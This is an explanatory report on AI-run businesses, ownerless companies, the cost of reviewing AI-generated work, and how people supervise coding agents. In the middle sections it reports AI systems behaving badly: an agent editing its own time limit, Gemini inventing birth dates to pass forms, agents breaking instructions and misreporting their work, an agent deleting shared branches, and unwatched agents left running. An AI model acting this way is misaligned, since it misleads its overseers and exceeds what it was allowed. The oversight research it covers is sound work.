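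Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson gave a more favourable assessment in June 2026, saying of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The article includes no financial accounts to support this, and Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the claim. In September, the company opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform it uses to run its autonomous businesses.

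### Businesses that have to cover their costs

An agent pays its own way only if

R ≥ G + H + C

where R is revenue from sales, G is the cost of goods, rent and advertising, H is the cost of human labour, and C is the cost of the model and computers. In the Stockholm café, C alone matches or exceeds R on many days. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona started with $21,000 in mid-April. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Some of the spending was for setting up, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the agent forgot past orders once they dropped out of the text the model could read at one time. Operators who shorten the record to save money therefore risk paying for the same napkins twice.

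Andon Market began with $100,000. After five months it had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of Luna's tokens, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent of $7,500 a month comes to $270,000 over the lease, so the original budget could not have covered even the rent.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's 13th day, says that revenue is growing. That may have been true, but revenue grows at almost any shop in its first two weeks, and the post also says that novelty brings people in only once.

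Petersson describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers, but SFGate's reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A clerk at Andon Market told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was in charge of the shop, with an AI keeping a checklist alongside him. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that when Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it needed a reminder of the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, which protects them from Luna's mistakes and means that H does not depend on Luna's sales.

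The most direct test so far of whether an AI system can pay its own way ended in December 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and ran five real online businesses. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 in capital, a US bank account, a debit card and a browser. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, not counting the cost of computing, which Andon Labs did not publish.

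| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending little. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about 24-hour delivery too strictly. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is weak evidence of business ability.

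Claude's results are more informative. Its businesses took in about $698, mostly from energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something. Faisal says about 4% is typical for businesses run by people. At that rate, with the same spending and average sale, Claude's revenue would have been about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, which is close to breaking even before counting the cost of computing. This assumes that extra orders cost nothing to fulfil.

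Few people could make a new business profitable in 77 hours either, since they would have to pay for advertising before they had regular customers. The test therefore doesn't show whether any of these businesses would have made money after six months. The models also had some human help. Faisal writes that the rules allowed none, but that Astra filed 21 requests for it and Gemini completed tasks that the other models sent to a person.

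Some of the difficulty came from forms designed for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude refused to enter a false birth date, while Gemini twice made one up. An invented birth date gets an agent past a form but makes the record less useful to anyone trying to find out who is behind the account.

Skyfall AI's figures sound better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one of the three businesses increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another was still 3% below its level at purchase. These figures don't show profit, and the percentages are hard to judge without the starting amounts. Skyfall also bought businesses that already had revenue, so its system didn't have to do the hardest part of Andon Labs' test. People provided the money for all this. In a July 2026 press release,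 Skyfall AI named Fidelity and five other investors, and described a team of 25 researchers.

The same is true of Andon Labs. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, backed the company, and its web page *Andon Labs* advertises "autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and lists a team of eight. An organisation described this way can still have staff and investors behind it. The income in these cases is real, but the claim that the business supports itself is still promotion.

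### Agents that nobody is watching

An agent with no income can keep running after its operator loses interest in it. Suppose an OpenClaw agent's heartbeat wakes it six times a day and each waking costs 20 cents. A prepaid balance of $100 would keep it running for about 83 days. If a card tops up the balance automatically, the agent could continue until the card expires, the developer retires the model or somebody notices the charges. An agent whose model runs on a spare computer at home needs only electricity and working hardware. MJ Rathbun's operator was still sending it messages after the attack, so it had not been abandoned in this way.

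The owner of a forgotten agent still pays for it and could stop it, and a billing record might identify them. But they may not remember that the agent exists, and they get nothing from its work. It would be reasonable to hold them responsible for leaving it on, but nobody is supervising it in the meantime. If the owner dies, the bank will eventually cancel the card and the computer will pass to an heir, who may not know what is running on it. If an agent used computers without permission, someone would also be paying to run it, without having agreed to.

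### Companies without members

A company could in theory replace the missing person. In 2014 and 2015 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that American law already allows a company that no person owns or runs. His argument relied on the limited liability company (LLC), a common business form whose owners, called members, do not normally have to pay its debts themselves.

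In Bayern's procedure, a person founds an LLC and becomes its only member. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, which requires the company to do what a particular program decides. The founder then gives the company whatever property it needs and resigns. The program is not a legal person, but the company is, so in effect the program could own property, make contracts and sue through it.

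The arrangement is weakest after the founder resigns, because under a model statute that many American states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, because the statute does not list it among the rules that founders may not change.

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that LLC law does not support this reading. The statutes assume that a company has members, and a judge could reasonably doubt that legislators meant to create ownerless companies by leaving one item off a list. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed that programs could control companies but thought this was dangerous. In his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, he argued that such companies would be most successful in crime. He added that governments often do not know who controls the companies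 they register, and that a company facing strict rules can move to a more lenient jurisdiction.

Scherer's objection, if correct, rules out a company with no members. It is much weaker against a company whose only member signs the papers and never looks at them again. LoPucki's concern applies to both. The one-member company is also easier to set up, because it needs no unusual reading of the statute and its member can be named when the bank asks who controls the account.

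A company without members would weaken accountability even if it were properly registered. Anyone it harmed could sue it and collect whatever was in its account, but there might be nobody to question, punish or order to behave differently. The founder might still be liable for setting it up carelessly, if they could be found. Andon Labs took nearly the opposite approach in San Francisco, where it employs the staff and its founders signed the lease.

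### Running with no living person behind it

An AI system that ran with no living person behind it would show that there isn't always someone who can currently stop an AI system or answer for it. People would still have made it, so it would still be consistent with the claim that everything an AI does begins with people. Such a system could exist only if several things were true at once.

- **Income:** The system would have to earn more than all its costs, including computing. None of Andon Labs' businesses has shown this, and Skyfall has published growth in revenue without a profit figure. A large enough gift would postpone the problem.
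- **Access to a model and a computer:** It would need a supplier that kept serving it, or its own hardware and someone to repair it. Models that run on personal devices remove the model company from the arrangement, but somebody still owns the device.
- **Money and contracts in its own name:** Agents have used bank accounts and debit cards, but on a platform that Andon Labs provided. Whether a company without members could hold them lawfully remains in dispute.
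- **Physical work:** A café needs staff, and Mona and Luna both recruited people, with Andon Labs behind them. A business that sells documents online can largely avoid this requirement.
- **Recovery from mistakes:** The system would have to notice its own errors and resist people trying to cheat it, for years. In Project Vend people had to step in repeatedly, and the test in December lasted just over three days.

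Today, only the requirement for physical work is largely met, and only for some businesses. The income requirement may be met next, because models are improving, but Claude's online businesses earned back only about 41% of what they spent, even before counting the cost of computing. An abandoned agent with a prepaid balance already meets a weaker version of the description, since it can act for weeks without anyone watching before the balance runs out.

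## What does checking AI work cost, and who bears the cost?

A model company's bill covers producing the work, but not checking it. Checking takes a competent person's time, which has not become cheaper as tokens have. A programmer can describe a change in one sentence and have 800 lines of code ten minutes later, but a colleague may need the whole afternoon to read them properly.

Software is a good place to study this imbalance because programmers keep records of their checking. In many teams, a colleague has to read and approve each pull request before the change joins the main code. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that AI agents started that many in September 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub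 Pull Requests* (2026) puts the rise in agents' pull requests at roughly sixfold. If these figures are right, the total from agents and people more than doubled in six months, while the number of people qualified to review them is very unlikely to have grown as much.

Engineers at Assembled, a software company, told their chief technology officer that they felt much faster after they started using agents. But the company was merging only slightly more changes, and the median wait for a first review had risen from 3.5 hours to over 16, according to Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written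 ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI review tools and so has an interest in the finding that review capacity is a bottleneck.

### Two costs and four kinds of task

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a whole economy around this imbalance. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.) The model gives every task two costs.

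The cost to automate a task is

c_A = i / K

where i is how hard the task is for a machine and K is the effective scale of automation, which combines computing power with recorded knowledge. As K grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate.

The cost to verify the result is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is the wage of the expert who checks it, t is how long the truth about the result takes to come out, and S is the expert's experience. A compiler reveals some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often see where something is heading without waiting. But experienced people also charge more, which can cancel out the saving.

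In the model, a firm automates a task if the cost of automating it (c_A) is below the human wage, and can afford to verify it if the cost of checking (c_H) is below B, the most the firm will pay for a check. These two conditions sort tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

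Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Agents can do 60 of them cheaply, people can afford to check 50, and 35 are in both groups. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks agents can do cheaply minus the share people can afford to check, here 10 percentage points. The runaway risk zone, which contains the tasks agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check, is larger, at 25 tasks. The difference comes from the 15 tasks that people can afford to check but agents cannot do cheaply, which reduce the gap without making anything safer. If computing became so cheap that agents could do all 100 tasks cheaply, people could still afford to check only 50, and the other 50 would be in the risk zone.

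A firm with a task in that zone can still release the work unchecked and keep the whole saving from automation. If the work fails later, some of the loss falls on customers, other companies or the public. Skipping the check can therefore be profitable for the firm even when it costs society as a whole more than it saves. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks sound when it arrives. One of their examples is code that passes all its functional tests but contains a hidden vulnerability.

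They measure the externality as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people verify, and τ is alignment, or how closely the agents' work matches what people wanted. With 1,000 pieces of work, 60% of them verified and τ at 0.9, X is 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 40 pieces.

Some of the model's more dramatic predictions depend on its details, unlike the incentive to release unchecked work. Catalini and colleagues count a check as human verification only while nobody can reduce it to a measurement. Once a programmer turns the check into an automatic test, they count it as execution, so human checking stays scarce partly because of how they define it.

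The cost formula is also debatable. It includes the whole wait until the truth is known, on the grounds that the expert is answerable for the result during that time. That assumption fits an investor who runs a fund better than a programmer who approves a change and moves on to other work.

Another assumption is that unverified work adds nothing to the economy's output, even if it is correct. But a firm that releases 1,000 unchecked translations, 980 of them fine, has produced something of value. The model also assumes that agents drift further from what people want as the gap widens, that AI checkers share the blind spots of the agents they check, and that people lose expertise as agents take over routine work. Each of these is plausible, but the equations don't establish any of them, and the curves in the diagrams are illustrations. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) starts from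 the same imbalance and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that firms should stop requiring people to review agents' code because agents can do it at lower cost.

### When a review pays for itself

Catalini and colleagues mostly treat B, the most a firm will pay for a check, as a given number. A short calculation shows where such a number could come from. A review pays when

q × p × L > c

where q is the share of errors the reviewer catches, p is the share of pieces of work with a serious error, L is now the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the review. The left side is the loss an average review prevents, so a firm that thinks only about money should set B equal to it.

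In an illustrative example, a reviewer catches 60% of errors, an error costs $5,000, and a review costs $100. How many errors reviewers really catch is a separate question.

| Error rate | Firm's share of the loss | Loss the firm avoids per review | Does the review pay for the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | $150 | Yes |
| 2% | 100% | $60 | No |
| 5% | 40% | $60 | No |
| 10% | 40% | $120 | Yes |

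A firm that bears the whole loss from an error should stop reviewing when the error rate falls below about 3.3%. If it bears only 40% of the loss, it will stop at about 8.3%. Between those rates, reviews prevent more loss than they cost overall, but the firm has no financial reason to do them.

Better models may help people outside the firm less than expected. At a 5% error rate, 1,000 pieces of work contain 50 errors, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them lets 20 through. If the error rate falls to 2% and the firm drops the review, all 20 errors get through, so customers receive as many as before while the firm saves $100,000 on reviews. If the firm also uses the cheaper process to produce twice as much, 40 errors get through.

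Some work may need a reviewer even when the average error rate is low. Suppose a tenth of the changes have an 11% error rate and the rest have a 1% rate, for an average of 2%. Reviewing everything would lose money, but reviewing only the risky tenth would prevent $330 of loss for each $100 spent. Assembled took a similar approach when it built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes and left people to read the others. This works only if risky changes can be identified before anyone has read them closely.

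Rare disasters complicate the calculation further. Suppose one unchecked change in 10,000 causes $20 million of damage. A reviewer who catches 60% of such errors prevents $1,200 of expected damage per change, which easily justifies a $100 review. But a small company with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than it has, so the same review is worth at most $60 to its owners. Insurance, or a law that makes someone else pay, could change that. Very few firms know their own error rate well enough to calculate this precisely, and their records don't include errors that nobody has found yet.

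### What happened inside several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured what firms did when agents arrived. It used data from Jellyfish, a company that helps employers track their engineering teams. The data cover coding activity on GitHub, calendar events, and "issues" in Jira, a program in which teams list tasks and mark them resolved once the work is in use.

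The August version covered 718 firms up to March 2026. The November version covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), a software writer, gives the November version's main results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
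| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Dividing these figures by one another gives a rough estimate of the labour that checking takes. For each resolved issue, firms used about 32% less coding labour than before but about 26% more review labour, so reviewing the agents' work took up part of the labour they saved.

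The estimates come from a before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in January and a similar firm waits until July. In the first half of the year, pull requests rise by 40% at the first firm and by 10% at the second. The 10% rise is an estimate of what would have happened at the first firm without agents, so the method attributes the remaining increase of roughly 30 percentage points to agents. Chen and Stratton make many such comparisons between firms that adopted agents at different times.

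This comparison works only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in timing comes from security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. That is reasonable, but a firm expecting a busy year might rush these steps, and a firm that buys agents might also reorganise its teams in the same month.

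*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same change occurred among 228 developers in repositories without agents. Without this control group, the change would have looked like an effect of the agents. Some developers in the control group may have been using AI privately, though, in which case the comparison understates AI's effect.

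The reviewers Awan studied sped up, while those at the firms Chen and Stratton studied slowed down. One possible reason is that an employer, unlike a volunteer project, can move paid staff from writing to reviewing. The August version found no significant effect on employment and ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total workforce. So these firms seem to have changed their engineers' work without cutting many jobs.

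The estimates are also changing quickly. In August, Chen and Stratton put the rise in pull requests at 23% and ruled out an increase in finished work above 12%. Three months later, with five more months of data and a somewhat different set of firms, their central estimate for finished work was just above 12%. Agents may have improved, or firms may have learned to use them. Finished work still grew much less than code. In August, they also checked whether issues had become bigger, which would hide an increase in output, and found no sign of it.

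Woodruff had written that most teams end up approving AI code without really reading it, but he withdrew that claim after reading the November version the next day. He thinks the extra comments, longer reviews and steady number of bug reports show that reviewers are catching bad code and sending it back. The August version supports him, because a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents. But bug reports would also have stayed level if agents' code had few serious bugs, or if the bugs had not surfaced yet. The data don't cover outages, and Woodruff suspects that firms paying for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

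Hiring may not shorten the queue quickly. People who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews, so new employees have to learn the system before they are much use as reviewers. The work falls on the longest-serving staff. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written changes caused outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code.

Chen and Stratton also project that if review continues at its present pace, software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then level off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, they project a rise of 341.4% over the same period, or about 35% a year. Both figures depend on their model holding for five years, in an industry where the estimates changed noticeably between August and November.

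The gap between the two projections also shows why firms will want to cut review. When finished code is waiting in a queue, each hour of review costs the firm an hour's wage and delays everything behind it. A firm can speed up approval with smaller changes, better tests and tools that help reviewers understand a change sooner. It can also let more changes through unread. Woodruff points out that time to approval falls either way, and a manager looking at a dashboard can't tell the two apart.

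### Writing code and shipping it

The same pattern appears outside large firms. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone. Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved batches of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases (versions meant for people to use).

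Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% increase in releases therefore comes from the two earlier generations of tools.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a production function in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more human attention. If code X and human effort H have equal weight at a single stage, the stage's output is

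Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code without adding human effort raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only about 26%. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights as long as the stage needs some human effort.

Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI may do so privately. This avoids the hidden AI use that could affect Awan's control group, but other changes on GitHub during the year could be counted as effects of AI. To check for this, they ran the same test on coding tools without AI.

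Their evidence that review causes the shortfall is less direct than Chen and Stratton's, because they infer a human bottleneck from how gains shrink, whereas Chen and Stratton timed the reviews. Many developers on GitHub work alone and have nobody to review their code, so testing, polishing and deciding what to build probably account for some of the shortfall. A release can also include any number of changes, so developers who write more code may put more into each release.

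Some of the sorting then falls to the public, because people looking for an app have more to sift through. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps grew in all four, though barely in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of them, and a larger share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

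### Volunteers as reviewers

A firm pays both the employee who uses the agent and the colleague who reads the result, so it at least has a reason to balance one person's work against the other's. In open-source software, the person who uses the agent and the person who checks the result are often strangers. Someone can send a project a change that cost a few cents to make, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, may spend an evening finding out that it doesn't work.

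LLVM, an open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, has a policy on this problem. Contributors may use any tools they like, but there must be "a human in the loop", and the contributor "is always the author and is fully accountable". Contributors must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to look at it, and must be able to answer questions about the work. They should also label contributions that contain a lot of generated material, and LLVM strongly recommends that they write the description of the change themselves.

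LLVM's policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and automated reviewers that post comments nobody has checked. The one exception is a bot that maintains certain build files. Contributors also may not use AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", because those exist to teach newcomers and are rarely urgent. The pull request that the agent MJ Rathbun sent to matplotlib would have broken at least two of these rules if it had been sent to LLVM.

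Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public* calls a contribution "extractive" when reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to a project's maintainers. LLVM's "golden rule", which rests on this idea, is that a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. Suppose maintainers spend half an hour reviewing each change from a stranger and accept one in ten. They then spend five hours reviewing for every change they accept. If a maintainer could have written that change in an hour, the project would have been better off without any of the ten.

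Maintainers used to accept such losses because a clumsy first change often came from someone who would stay, improve and eventually review other people's work. Sending even a bad change took real effort, so it was a sign of interest. It is a weaker sign now that code can be generated with little effort. LLVM still wants newcomers and advises them to begin with small changes they fully understand. It objects to contributors who pass a maintainer's comments straight to a language model, because nobody learns anything.

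LLVM has also reduced the work of refusing a contribution. A maintainer who suspects a violation can paste in a standard reply that asks the contributor to justify the change, and can label the change "extractive" so that other reviewers know where to spend their time. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the discussion. A contributor can do some of the reviewer's work in advance by supplying a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether certain code changes preserve a program's meaning. The policy gives such a proof as an example of a strong sign of value.

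The policy's weak point is that anyone can claim to have read the code. A maintainer can check by asking questions, but that takes up the time the policy is meant to save. It is also hard to hold a stranger fully accountable. The project can ban a careless contributor, but that person may come back under another name, and the maintainers still have to fix anything they merged by mistake.

In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, voted to forbid contributions made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, quality and ethics. A ban means maintainers don't have to judge the merits of AI-assisted changes, but they still have to recognise them. It also excludes careful contributors who used AI and checked every line. In October 2025 Fedora, another version of Linux, adopted a policy that lets contributors use AI if they take responsibility for the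 result and disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from a tool.

LLVM copied some of its wording from Fedora's proposal and then added stricter rules, such as the one protecting beginners' tasks. Fedora asks less of contributors, so it depends more on their honesty and on reviewers having spare time. Gentoo's ban would keep out more useful fixes as models improve, but better code would answer only one of the three objections behind the ban. The council kept the option to reconsider if someone could show that a tool raised none of them.

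## How do people supervise an AI agent while it works?

A reviewer who reads a finished code change sees only part of what the agent did. The agent may also have opened a file of passwords, installed a package or deleted a folder, and these actions may not show up in the code. To prevent them, someone has to limit the agent before it starts or stop it while it is running.

### From a goal to an action

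An agent's language model turns a person's goal into a plan, and the framework around the model carries out the plan with tools. Passi and Singh call the difference between what the person asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

Mistakes can happen at either step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a software project. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Passi and Singh give an example of a mistake during execution. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that runs experiments and writes them up, had a time limit for each experiment. When experiments ran over, it tried to edit the code to extend the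 limit instead of making the experiments faster.

When people give an agent a goal, they also leave it some decisions about how to reach it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how people and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, divided the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A model read the transcripts and judged who had decided what, so the percentages are rough.

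In the same data, a novice's prompt typically led to 5 actions and 600 words of text, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts are best able to judge the work, but they also have the most to read, about 15 minutes' worth per prompt.

Steering, one of the kinds of oversight that Passi and Singh distinguish, comes before the agent carries out its task. It includes configuring the agent, for example by limiting which folders it can open, and guiding it, for example by revising its plan.

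### One fly for the whole group

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory does this by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the flies. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so a check of the output alone would have passed it. When the team reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used one fly, for which it had plenty of data, to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, but a different fly could have led to a wrong answer in a file that looked just as orderly.

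Another task was to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging in each video frame. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the data with a graph of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong. The graph is far more useful to a supervisor than a complete log because it takes seconds to read.

But it misses some errors. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB starts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame. When this happens, the code still runs and the lines still alternate.

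Passi and Singh argue that people can supervise an agent effectively only if they know enough about what it can do and where it fails, can observe its actions sufficiently, have meaningful control over it, and can intervene in time. In the case of the single fly, the team knew how the analysis should work and had a record of the run. They could have controlled the method by writing it into the prompt. But if someone had already published the result, the team would have found the error too late.

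Controlling an agent through detailed prompts also has drawbacks. The team debated how much of the method a prompt should contain. For an ordinary user, spelling out every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent, but the agent fills in any steps the prompt leaves out. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt, but the detailed prompt cost more because it used more tokens.

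According to Passi and Singh, the companies that build agents concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, because a confirmation button is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. The button is little help to users who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh cite Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which needed 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Checking how it reached the answer would have meant reading 7,230 words.

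The laboratory team examined records after each run instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what a live supervisor would have to notice than of how often live supervisors notice it. Passi and Singh also don't measure whether agents that meet all four conditions cause fewer failures.

### What developers do while an agent runs

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with their agents and reviewed the results, but they rarely watched an agent work, because they tended to give it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through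 a task was unreliable. One developer found that the agent "doesn't get back on track" and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

A year later, more people said they were watching the agent work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Agents had taken on longer tasks by then, which may have given people more to watch, though people may also overstate their diligence in surveys. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

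Usage logs are a useful check on surveys because they record what people did. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

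Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. An agent that asks when it is unsure needs less watching, provided that someone answers. The operator of another agent, MJ Rathbun, usually told it not to ask.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found a different balance in session logs that open-source developers had chosen to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. The two studies covered different users and months, and Anthropic sorted its sessions by task complexity, so the disagreement is hard to resolve. Until someone resolves it, a supervisor would be unwise to rely on the agent to ask for clarification.

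Baumann and colleagues also found that users objected to what the agent had done after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. Users therefore make most corrections between turns, after the agent has acted.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied what developers objected to. They used a model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back.

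| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work | 23% |
| Produced faulty code | 18% |

An episode could fall into more than one group, and the table leaves out the less common ones. The misreporting is a particular problem for supervisors because many of them follow a run by reading the agent's own progress messages. About 90% of the episodes took extra effort from developers or reduced their trust, but did no irreversible damage. Among the episodes that visibly ended in a fix, 91% needed an explicit correction from the user. This is limited evidence that agents need people, because Tang and colleagues counted only problems that a user had objected to. The data leave out mistakes that agents noticed and corrected by themselves, as well as mistakes that nobody noticed.

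### Approval fatigue

For most of its history, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people have to approve requests so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

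A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and its user should refuse 70 of them. A careful user refuses those 70 and has an approval rate of 93%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 70 requests at random has the same approval rate, but approves about 65 of the 70 bad ones. If all the requests were harmless, a user who approved only 93% of them would be too cautious. The increase to 97% could mean that agents improved and made fewer bad requests, or that users grew tired and refused fewer of them.

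Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they were evidently reading some of what it showed them. They may read plans more carefully than requests to run single commands, because a plan usually describes a whole piece of work, while command requests can arrive by the dozen. But agents may also propose bad plans more often than bad commands, in which case people could be reading both with equal care.

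An experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

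The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 requests. But fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in a session. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may not have cared because the command could not damage anything of theirs.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was announcing that a classifier that automatically checks each action would replace manual approval as the default on most of its plans. Willison wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection against malicious instructions, but he did not dispute its account of fatigue.

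Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands in advance.

### Selective supervision or inattention?

Anthropic interprets its February data as showing that people change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people get better at supervising because they save their attention for the moments that need it.

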